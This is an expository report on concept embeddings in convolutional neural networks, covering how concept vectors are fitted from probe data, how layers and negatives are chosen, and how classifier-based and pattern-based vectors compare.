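# Concept embeddings in convolutional neural networks: how to build them, test them and compare networks with them

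## What a concept embedding is

A concept embedding links an idea that people can name, such as "head", "striped" or "wooden", to a direction in the internal activations of a trained neural network. The networks in this report are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes them as a cornerstone of computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers. A CNN trained to detect pedestrians outputs only their positions, but its inner layers may also carry information about heads or legs. A concept embedding is a way to find out whether they do.

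Much of the demand for concept embeddings comes from safety assessment. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, cites the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, which treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important safeguard. Nobody can inspect millions of unlabelled weights by eye, but concept embeddings let an inspector at least check whether a network's internals are consistent with known facts, for instance that eyes usually belong to something that can move. Developers also use them to find errors. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a method that takes a misclassified image and searches for a mix of concept vectors that corrects the answer when added to the activations. The concepts in that mix suggest what went wrong. Concept embeddings are also used to compare networks, since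 two networks with the same accuracy can differ a good deal inside.

### From an image to activation maps

A colour image enters a CNN as a block of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Most CNNs then replace negative sums with zero. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, and the stack of all channels is the layer's activation map for that image.

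The next layer repeats the operation on the activation map, and each of its filters spans all the channels. In an example from Quinton and Chin's lecture slides, *CPEN400D Part12 convolutional neural networks*, an image of 200 × 200 positions and 3 colours becomes a map of 190 × 190 positions and 48 channels, then one of 186 × 186 positions and 128 channels. Each filter in the second layer covers 5 × 5 positions across all 48 channels, so it has 1,200 weights and can respond to combinations of the simpler patterns detected by the first layer. Deeper layers usually have fewer positions and more channels. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, turns a 224 × 224 image into a final map of 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels.

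An activation pixel is the list of channel values at one position in a layer's activation map, and it roughly describes one region of the image. The layer's feature space is the space of all activations it can produce. For a concept located in part of the image, such as a head, researchers usually work with activation pixels, which are points in a space with one axis per channel. For a concept that describes the whole image, they treat either the entire map or the list of channel averages as one point.

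A made-up layer with two channels and 2 × 2 positions is enough to show what can happen in such a space. Suppose that the image contains a head, a wheel, a leaf and some plain background, one in each quarter:

| Position | Content | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | head | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Top right | wheel | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | leaf | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
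| Bottom right | background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 1 has the same value for the head and the wheel, so no cut-off on that channel can separate them. Channel 2 can't separate the head from the leaf for the same reason. The sum of the channels isolates the head, with any cut-off between 3 and 6. This sum is proportional to how far a point lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) isolates the wheel, and its reverse isolates the leaf. The two channels therefore represent three concepts, though no concept has its own channel.

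### Why single channels rarely match single concepts

Real networks behave similarly. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the last map of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Channel 1660 responds strongly to images of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To rule out a shared visual feature, they checked which channels in the preceding layer activate it, and found rather different sets for the two classes. They then split every such channel into two new ones, one per class, by cutting the connections that mattered mainly for the other class. On average, the new channels had 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own class, and −9% and −21% for the other. This is fairly direct evidence that one channel was detecting two separate concepts.

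Hesse and colleagues give two possible causes. Training may not favor aligning concepts with channels, or the network may represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has channels, which is called superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition is still a hypothesis and that channels with several meanings do not prove it.

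One concept can also be spread across many channels. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single channel for each concept with a learned weighting of all channels, mostly in AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers. In the fifth layer, the weighting located the concept at least as well as the single channel for 75.7% of concepts, and did at least as well at telling whether an image contained the concept for 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects, where the learned weights overfitted or training was unstable. When Fong and Vedaldi varied the number of channels, performance at locating concepts peaked at about 8 channels for object parts and materials, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

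Their evidence that channels are shared needs careful interpretation. In the locating task, about 15% of the channels in AlexNet's first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts, but the average for that layer would have been 10.7 whatever the network had learned, because the test had far more concepts than channels. *VisionLogic* (2025) still supports the general picture, as it found a many-to-many relation between learned features and visual concepts in both a ResNet and a vision transformer.

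Still, channels align with concepts much better than random directions do. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the feature space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each of the 256 new channels was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts matched by some channel fell by 80%. The following layers can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network is just as accurate as the original. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how well channels align with concepts. The rotation doesn't affect a method that can choose any direction, because the concept vector can rotate with the space.

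This is why the field moved from channels to directions. A single channel is still a direction, such as (1, 0) or (0, 1) in the small example. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a unit that responded to underwater images and yielded two directions, one for general scenes such as coral and one for scuba divers. The two merged into one under a coarser setting of the same method, so the number of concepts found in a unit depends partly on the setting the researcher chooses. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the idea that every concept is a direction, and regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

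### The reading test

A concept embedding can be understood as the result of a test: can a deliberately simple model predict the concept from the activations alone? Researchers collect example images with and without the concept, run them through the finished network, and keep only the activations of one layer. They fit a small model to some of these activations and check its predictions on the rest. The usual choice is linear:

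score = w · a + b

Here a is the activation, w (the concept vector) is a list with one weight per channel, b is a constant, and w · a is the sum of the products of matching entries. A positive score counts as "concept present". In the small example, w = (1, 1) and b = −5 give the head a score of 1 and the wheel a score of −2.

The model should be simple so that its success can be credited to the network rather than to the model itself. Everything that a layer contains about an image was already in the image. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) explains this with information theory: if Z is computed from Y and Y from X, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. A powerful enough model, such as a second CNN, could find heads in the raw pixels, so its success on a layer's activations would reveal little about that layer.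 A linear model can only weigh and add the activations, so if it succeeds, the network's earlier layers must have done the difficult processing. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in front of them.

They measured the effect in ResNet-50 by fitting linear models that predict the ImageNet class from successive layers. The error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last map. Part of that drop is an artefact, because they averaged each channel over all positions, which gave the linear models three numbers to work with at the input and 2,048 at the last map. Six successive maps in the middle of the network can be compared more fairly because they all have 1,024 channels, and across them the error still fell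 from 0.77 to 0.51.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of such tests on language models, reports that Pimentel and colleagues object to the restriction. They argue that the most complex reader should be preferred because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. This is right for estimating that amount. But the amount can only shrink from layer to layer, and people usually want to know how accessible the network has made a concept.

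Even a linear model can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the error of their linear models fall from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small, untrained CNN. A good score should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score on the same network before training. A bad score shows only that a linear model cannot recover the property at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions in language models, points out.

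A reader's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that every filter in the layer after the small example computes some multiple of channel 1 minus channel 2. The head then produces 0, like the background. A linear reader can still find the head in the example's activations, but later layers cannot distinguish it from the background. Belinkov describes a real case in language models, where readers recovered a property that was useless for the model's task because it had been the same in every training example. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

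### Other ways to tie concepts to a network

The methods described so far are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained network without changing its weights. Developers can instead build concepts into the network during training. In a concept bottleneck model, they train one layer so that each unit represents one named concept, and the final prediction has to pass through those units. The network therefore uses the concepts by design, but training requires concept labels and a list of concepts that covers the task. Accuracy tends to fall if the list has gaps. The units may also encode other information that helps the prediction, a problem known as leakage. A variant called the concept embedding model represents each concept with several units instead of one, which recovers accuracy but increases leakage. Despite its name, this variant learns its concepts while the network is being trained,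 so it differs from the post-hoc embeddings described here.

Post-hoc methods differ in where the concepts come from. If researchers have labelled examples, they can choose a concept beforehand and look for its direction. TCAV does this with whole images, while Network Dissection and Net2Vec use marked image regions. The result is easy to interpret, but the method can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. Researchers without labels use clustering or matrix factorisation to find recurring patterns in the activations, then name each pattern by looking at the images that produce it. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that this approach covers the network's main concepts by design, but that some of the patterns may mean nothing to a person.

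### Three measures

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine of two vectors runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) it is 1 / (1.41 × 1) = 0.71. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi found a cosine of 0.81 between their vectors for "dog" and "cat". This is a strong resemblance, since random directions in a space with 256 axes typically have cosines within about 0.06 of zero. But the cosine depends on how the vectors were fitted. When Fong and Vedaldi fitted them to whole images instead of marked regions, the nearest neighbour of "dog" was "muzzle".

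Intersection over union (IoU) compares two masks, usually one drawn by people and one predicted from activations. It is the area in both masks divided by the area in at least one of them. Suppose channel 1 of the small example predicts "head" wherever its value exceeds 2. It marks two positions, one of which is right, so the IoU is 1 / 2 = 0.5. Scores for single channels in real networks are often far lower. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04.

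The F1 score combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the same prediction, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Researchers often prefer F1 to accuracy because most concepts are rare. If 5 images out of 100 contain a head, a model that never predicts one is 95% accurate, but its F1 score is 0 because it finds none of the heads.

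## Choosing the examples and the layer

Before fitting a concept vector, researchers have to choose a layer and the example images, known as probe data. Only the examples define the concept in the fit, and a label such as "striped" has no effect. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, in which the user defines a concept by choosing a set of images. For one test, they collected only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. If all the striped examples show animals and none of the comparison images do, a vector for "animal" will separate the two sets just as well as one for "striped".

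In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a classifier can be when it relies on such side information. For each of 148 kinds of object, they fitted a linear classifier to a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then fitted a second classifier, using as positives 50 images that the first had wrongly classified as containing the object. None of the second classifier's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. The second classifier did get some information about the object indirectly, because the first had selected its positive images. Even so, features that also occur without the object were enough to achieve most of the first classifier's advantage over guessing.

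### Which images to use as negatives

The vector depends as much on the negatives as on the positives. In the made-up layer from the previous section, the head has the activation (3, 3), the wheel (3, 0), the leaf (0, 3) and the background (0, 0). A simple way to get a vector is to subtract the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives. With the background as the negative, the vector for "head" is (3, 3), and the head scores higher than everything else. With the wheel as the negative, the vector is (0, 3). This vector separates the head from the wheel, but it gives the leaf the same score as the head.

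Researchers often draw the negatives at random from the network's training images. The vector then represents the difference between images with the concept and ordinary images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the vector's direction depends partly on which images are drawn. Some of the random images may also contain the concept.

Negatives can also come from other concepts. For "striped", Kim and colleagues used dotted and meshed textures. The resulting vector shows only which of these textures an image resembles most, so it may not separate stripes from a plain wall. This choice suits fine distinctions such as brown against black hair, where vectors fitted against random images tend to overlap. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction, also takes its negatives from other concepts, and computes the vector as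 a difference of means.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show what can go wrong with either choice. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma and fitted vectors for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The vectors were only 50–65% accurate with random negatives, and 60–75% accurate with negatives that doctors had labelled as lacking any such structure. But with the labelled negatives, the vector for regular structures resembled the one for irregular structures more than any other concept's, although the two have opposite meanings. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because both were fitted against the same negatives, so that each largely represented the presence of vascular structures of any kind. They concluded that neither set of vectors was fit for use. Irregular structures would be the natural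 negatives for isolating regularity, since they differ from the positives only in that respect.

### Where labelled examples come from

Few image collections have labels for concepts as well as for whole objects. These are the main sources:

| Dataset | What it labels | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | about 1,200 concepts, from colours to scenes, in 63,305 images | enough examples of rare concepts; a uniform style of image |
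| Pascal VOC | 20 kinds of object; later extensions add parts and surroundings | size and variety |
| MS COCO | outlines of objects and key points on people, in 118,287 training images | outlines of body parts; textures and materials |
| ImageNetS50 | outlines of objects from 50 ImageNet classes | parts, textures and materials |

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden for Network Dissection by merging five existing datasets, including parts of Pascal. The labels cover 584 objects, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, as well as scenes. Most apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Textures and scenes have labels only for the whole image, and software assigned the colours. A concept needed only ten examples to be included, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended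 version of the paper. A revised edition, Broden+, merges near-duplicates and requires at least 20 examples, but drops the colours.

Labels can also come from other annotations. MS COCO includes marked points on people, such as wrists and ankles, and Schwalbe turned these into masks for nine body parts. This gives at least 40,000 examples of each part, although masks built from points only approximate the true outlines.

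When datasets are merged, the images for different concepts may also differ in subject matter. *CoProNN* (2024), a paper on another method of explaining image classifiers, reports that Broden's "striped" images show animal patterns, such as tiger and fish stripes, while its "dotted" and "chequered" images show clothing and materials or come from drawing software. A vector that separates striped from dotted images may therefore partly reflect the difference between animals and fabric.

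### How much the probe data changes the result

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used the same methods to explain one network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two different parts of Broden: 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and 10,103 from Pascal.

The explanations differed greatly between the two datasets. One method, which predicts the network's output from the concepts present in an image, explained "ice hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels to about half of 123 channels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement). For example, it labelled one channel a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

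Concept vectors were no more consistent. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one vector for each of 32 concepts on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The mean cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.09. In this 512-channel layer, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two versions had little in common. Yet both worked well on their own dataset, where the chance that an image with the concept scored higher than one without it averaged 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the fitting, and comparing vectors fitted on two halves of the same dataset would show how much.

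The datasets differ in ways that could explain the rest. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so 50 random negatives would include about six images with dogs if drawn from Pascal and usually none if drawn from ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resembles the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they retrained only the network's last layer on the probe images, with the network's original predictions as targets. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data. Later work supports their main finding that explanations depend on the probe data. *CoProNN* found a strong dependence for animal classes, and the melanoma study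 shows that changing the negatives alone can change an explanation.

In their second experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well linear models can predict concepts with how well a network predicts the classes that those concepts are supposed to explain. They used average precision, which is high if images with the concept rank above the others, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts could be compared. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and one explanation of it relied on toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The researchers doubt that a network uses bathtubs to recognize bathrooms if bathtubs are harder for it to recognize.

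However, this comparison favors the classes, because their scores come from networks trained specifically to predict them. The concept scores come from linear models on top of a network trained for another task, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A low concept score could therefore reflect a shortage of labels rather than a gap in what the network has learned. The vector is unreliable in either case, so it still makes sense to leave out concepts that the linear model predicts poorly on new images. The number of concepts should also be limited, since people in the study recognized 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32.

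### Making examples from image patches

If no suitable labels exist, researchers can build their own examples. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, did this for body parts:

1. They selected about 2,680 boxes around people in MS COCO, each with an area of at least 20,000 pixels.
2. They applied ICE, a method that finds recurring activation patterns without labels, to three layers of the object detector YOLOv5s. This produced ten patterns per layer.
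3. They inspected the 30 patterns, chose three that corresponded to "legs", "head" and "torso", and cut out 100 image patches for each.
4. For each example, they took 1 to 5 patches of one concept, rescaled them by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and pasted them onto an image of random noise measuring 640 × 480 pixels.

Judging 30 patterns takes much less work than drawing 300 outlines. The noise also removes the concept's usual surroundings, so the vector can't depend on them.

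The drawback is that the synthetic images look nothing like the photographs on which the detectors were trained. The patches have sharp artificial edges, and they may activate the network differently from a leg in a street scene. Mikriukov and colleagues tested the vectors on further synthetic images, with the other two body parts as negatives. A high F1 score for the leg vector means that it separates leg patches from head and torso patches, which is easier than finding legs in a photograph. The researchers mention natural scenes as an alternative background. Testing the vectors on a few dozen hand-labelled photographs would be a useful additional check.

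The patches also depend on the network that supplied them. They show legs to which YOLOv5s responds strongly and probably leave out legs that it misses. This matters when the same patches are used to compare several networks, as in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023), by the same team. The F1 scores are somewhat reassuring. With vectors fitted to the full activation map, the best layer reached 0.94 in YOLOv5s and, in two other detectors, 0.94 (Faster R-CNN) and 0.89 (SSD). The patches can therefore be recognized from the activations of networks that weren't used to select them, though those networks might have grouped body parts differently.

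### Which layer to use

Sampling layers evenly over the depth of the network is a good start. Mikriukov and colleagues took seven layers from each classifier and ten from each detector, skipping the shallowest because the concepts they were looking for were complex shapes and body parts. Results from a single layer can be misleading. In Faster R-CNN, the F1 score for body parts, using vectors with one weight per channel, was 0.73 in the third layer sampled, 0.55 in the fourth and 0.95 in the ninth. In SSD, the score peaked at the sixth of ten layers, so the best position in one network may not be the best in another.

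Many CNNs consist of blocks of several layers, and it is better to take activations from a block's output than from the layers inside it. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to its input, so the inner layers hold only the change, while the output holds everything the block passes on. A concept that the block carries forward unchanged could be missing from its inner layers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a block's output. Mikriukov and colleagues used layers inside the blocks of ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN, and this choice may account for some of the jumps in their scores.

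Researchers usually expect colours and textures to appear in early layers, and objects and their parts in late ones. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for objects rose with depth. Accuracy for colours was high throughout, so an early layer is sufficient for them but not required. Textures fit the expectation less well. Mikriukov and colleagues measured an F1 score for stripes, zigzags and dots from the Broden dataset of 0.67 in the first of seven layers of ResNet-50 and 0.98 in the sixth. Later layers have more channels, which helps a linear model. They may also separate the images by subject, since the striped ones mostly show animals. For concepts tied to a location, accuracy can fall with depth. Nicolson and colleagues found this in the later layers for dark corners and borders in skin images.

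Because of these exceptions, the layer should be chosen by its performance on images kept out of the fit. Performance on the fitted images is no use here, because a layer usually has far more activation values than there are examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their linear models classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. Choosing the best of ten layers also inflates the winning score, so a third set of images is needed for the final figure. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of their data for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for reporting.

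Accuracy scores do not always identify one best layer. Nicolson and colleagues could detect "striped" with more than 96% accuracy in every layer of ResNet-50 that they tested. In such cases they recommend keeping vectors from several layers, because different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. In a network trained on simple synthetic shapes, the vectors for "cross" were more than 93% accurate in every layer, yet the vectors from two layers led to opposite conclusions about whether a cross made a certain class more or less likely.

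## Fitting a concept vector from whole images

TCAV includes a simple method for turning example images into a concept vector, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV). The method treats each image as a single point in the layer's feature space, so researchers only have to label whether an image shows the concept, not where the concept appears.

1. Run the positive and negative images through the network and keep the chosen layer's activation map for each one.
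2. Write out each map as one long list of numbers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the positives from the negatives.
4. Take the classifier's weights as the CAV, usually rescaled to length 1.

The classifier's boundary is the set of points where the score w · a + b is zero. It is a line with two channels, a plane with three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane with more. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and is called its normal. An activation's score doesn't change when it moves parallel to the boundary. A step along w raises the score more than an equally long step in any other direction, so w is a natural candidate for the direction of the concept.

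Kim and colleagues warn that the method produces a vector even if the positive images are chosen at random. A layer usually has far more activation values than there are examples, so infinitely many planes can separate the training images, whatever their labels. The vector therefore depends on the rule for choosing a plane. The usual choice for CAVs is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two sets. Logistic regression instead converts each score into a probability and picks the weights that make the correct labels most probable.

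### Three shapes of vector

Writing out the whole map gives a 3D vector, with one weight for every channel at every position. Averaging the map first gives a smaller vector. For a layer with C channels and H × W positions, the options are:

| Shape | What happens to the map first | Number of weights | In ResNet-50's last map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | nothing | C × H × W | 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 |
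| 1D | average over positions | C | 2,048 |
| 2D | average over channels | H × W | 7 × 7 = 49 |

In the made-up layer with two channels, a head has the activation (3, 3), a wheel (3, 0), a leaf (0, 3) and plain background (0, 0). Averaging over channels turns both the wheel and the leaf into 1.5, so a 2D vector, which registers only how strongly the layer responds at each position, cannot tell them apart. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest 2D vectors for concepts with a usual place in the image, such as "sky" or "ground". In their own tests on textures and body parts, the best F1 score of any 2D vector, across all the layers of six networks, was 0.66. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.5, since one test image in three showed the concept. The test was hard for 2D vectors because location carried little information about these concepts, but the result supports the view that concept information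 lies mainly in the channels.

A 1D vector ignores location. An image with a head in one quarter and background in the rest averages to (0.75, 0.75) wherever the head is, so the vector can recognize heads in places where no training image had one. But an image with a wheel, a leaf and two quarters of background has the same average. No 1D vector can separate these two images, because averaging removes the information about whether both channels were active at the same position. 1D vectors are not fully independent of an object's size, although Mikriukov and colleagues describe them that way. A head that fills two quarters would average to (1.5, 1.5), and in a map with 49 positions, an object that covers only one of them contributes very little to the average.

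A 3D vector can represent anything a 1D or 2D vector can. It acts as a 1D vector if its weights are the same at every position, and as a 2D vector if they are the same for every channel. It can also represent a concept such as "blue at the top". However, the classifier has to learn the weights for each position separately, so training on heads that always appear at the top left doesn't help it detect heads at the bottom right. Even a 3D vector can't separate images of a head from images of a wheel and a leaf if all three can appear anywhere, because its score is still a sum over positions, and the two kinds of image have the same average score over all placements. Fitting the vector to single activation pixels avoids this problem but requires marked image regions. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend 1D vectors as the default, mainly because repeated fits give more consistent results.

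### Why classifier weights can point the wrong way

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, object to using classifier weights as the direction of a concept. The weights are those that best separate the two sets, which often requires cancelling out noise. Noise here means anything in the activations unrelated to the concept, including other concepts.

Suppose that a layer with two channels has the activation

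x = y (1, 0) + n (1, 1)

where y is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if not, and n is noise that affects both channels equally. Adding the concept to an image always moves the activation by (1, 0), so this is the concept's true direction. If n is either 0 or 2, there are four possible activations:

| Concept y | Noise n | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
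| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |

The true direction, (1, 0), is a poor detector because a noisy image without the concept scores 2, while a clean image with it scores only 1. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly by subtracting the noise in channel 2 from channel 1, so a classifier will learn them instead. But these weights are 45 degrees from the true direction (a cosine of 0.71), and they give channel 2 as much weight as channel 1 even though the concept never affects channel 2.

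Classifiers fitted to brain recordings have the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that such a classifier may give weight to brain areas with no relevant signal, because those areas help cancel correlated noise.

The 45-degree error is harmless for detection, but it matters when researchers move activations along the vector to see how the output for a class responds. A step of (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so it adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of noise. Suppose the rest of the network uses only channel 2, and the output rises with it. The concept then has no effect on the output, but a step along (1, −1) lowers the output, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers it.

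The example is extreme because the noise is identical in both channels. Pahde and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which the shared noise has variance 1 and points in the direction (sin τ, cos τ), and each channel also has independent noise with variance σ². Among weights of the form (1, w₂), the score is least noisy for

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

They prove that both logistic regression and SVMs tend to favor these less noisy weights over the true direction. With τ = 45° and no independent noise, the formula gives w₂ = −1, as in the example. With independent noise of variance σ² = 0.5, it gives w₂ = −0.5, and the angle between the weights and the true direction shrinks to 27°. The weights match the true direction only if the shared noise is parallel or perpendicular to it.

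Differences in scale between channels also distort the vector. If one channel's values become 1,000 times larger, the concept's effect on that channel grows by the same factor, but the weight from an unpenalized logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling the channels before the fit reduces this error, but according to Pahde and colleagues, researchers often skip this step.

### The pattern-based vector

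Pahde and colleagues solve the problem by reversing the prediction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label:

a ≈ t h + c

Here t is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, h is the vector they want, and c is a constant activation. They choose h and c to minimize the squared error, which amounts to a separate simple regression for each channel. The solution is

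h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. This can be simplified further. Let p be the share of positives, and let m₊ and m₋ be the mean activations of the positives and negatives. The covariance is then p (1 − p) (m₊ − m₋) and the variance of t is p (1 − p), so

h = m₊ − m₋

The pattern-based vector is therefore the difference between the two means. In the table above, the positives average (2, 1) and the negatives average (1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the true direction. The noise cancels because it is equally strong in both sets.

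Researchers who already have a classifier can convert its weights with a formula from brain imaging that *Spatiotemporal Decoding* also uses. They multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations and divide by the variance of the target, y. In the example, the variances of the two channels are 1.25 and 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), and dividing by the variance of y, 0.25, gives (1, 0) again.

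The difference of means is correct only if the noise is unrelated to the label. Suppose n averages 1 higher in the positives, perhaps because most of the striped images show animals and n represents "animal". The difference of means becomes (2, 1), which is 27 degrees off, while (1, −1) still recovers y exactly. So the pattern-based vector depends heavily on choosing negatives that differ from the positives only in the concept. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

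### How the two kinds of vector perform

To measure the error in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts that they could add and remove. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a set of 12,611 hand X-rays. They also generated artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. They defined the true direction for each test image as the difference between its activations with and without the concept.

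In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older CNN, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the SVM vectors did. The SVM vectors were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The theory predicts this, but the cosine comparison favors the pattern-based vector because that vector is itself an estimate of the average difference between activations with and without the concept.

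The bird images provide a more independent test. Since all other parts varied at random, a network has to respond to the defining part to classify the birds correctly. Pahde and colleagues found that moving the activations of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, a compact CNN, along pattern-based vectors changed the class score in the same direction for every image of a class. In these two networks, classifier vectors gave mixed results, even though most of them detected the part in new images with more than 90% accuracy. In ResNet-18, both kinds of vector gave consistent results.

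Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to repair networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp or the brightness. They trained each network further, penalising any change in its output when activations move along the vector. If the vector is accurate, the network should stop relying on the artefact, and its accuracy should rise on test images that all contain the artefact. The table gives that accuracy in percent. "Classifier" is the best result from four types of linear model (SVM, logistic, ridge and lasso regression).

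| Network | Timestamp: no repair | Classifier | Pattern | Brightness: no repair | Classifier | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28 | 37 | 69 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| ResNet-50 | 51 | 69 | 71 | 48 | 55 | 59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55 | 67 | 72 | 46 | 75 | 75 |
| Vision transformer | 67 | 72 | 73 | 38 | 62 | 61 |

The pattern-based vector does as well or better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the gap is large only for the timestamp in VGG16. Repairing the brightness problem in VGG16 with the SVM vector reduced accuracy on unaltered X-rays from 78% to 69%, whereas the pattern-based vector left it at 78%. The choice of vector made almost no difference to accuracy for a real artefact, band-aids in the skin photographs, partly because the band-aids had little effect on most of the networks even before the repair.

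In an earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues found that the pattern-based vector raised ResNet-18's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 48% to only 67%, compared with 74% for logistic regression. They suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the brightness, which is the weakness of the difference of means described above. In the same version, no classifier vector raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the brightened images above 50%, while in the later version all four classifier vectors raised it to at least 70%. The size of the pattern-based vector's advantage therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers set up the repair.

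### What the methods cost

In the same year, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at almost the same vector, but their aim was a faster replacement for the SVM. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the positives and rescales the result to length 1. Since the mean of all images is p m₊ + (1 − p) m₋, the subtraction gives (1 − p) (m₊ − m₋). The FastCAV vector therefore has the same direction as the pattern-based vector, whatever the sizes of the two sets. To use the vector as a detector, Schmalwasser and colleagues place the boundary at the mean of all images.

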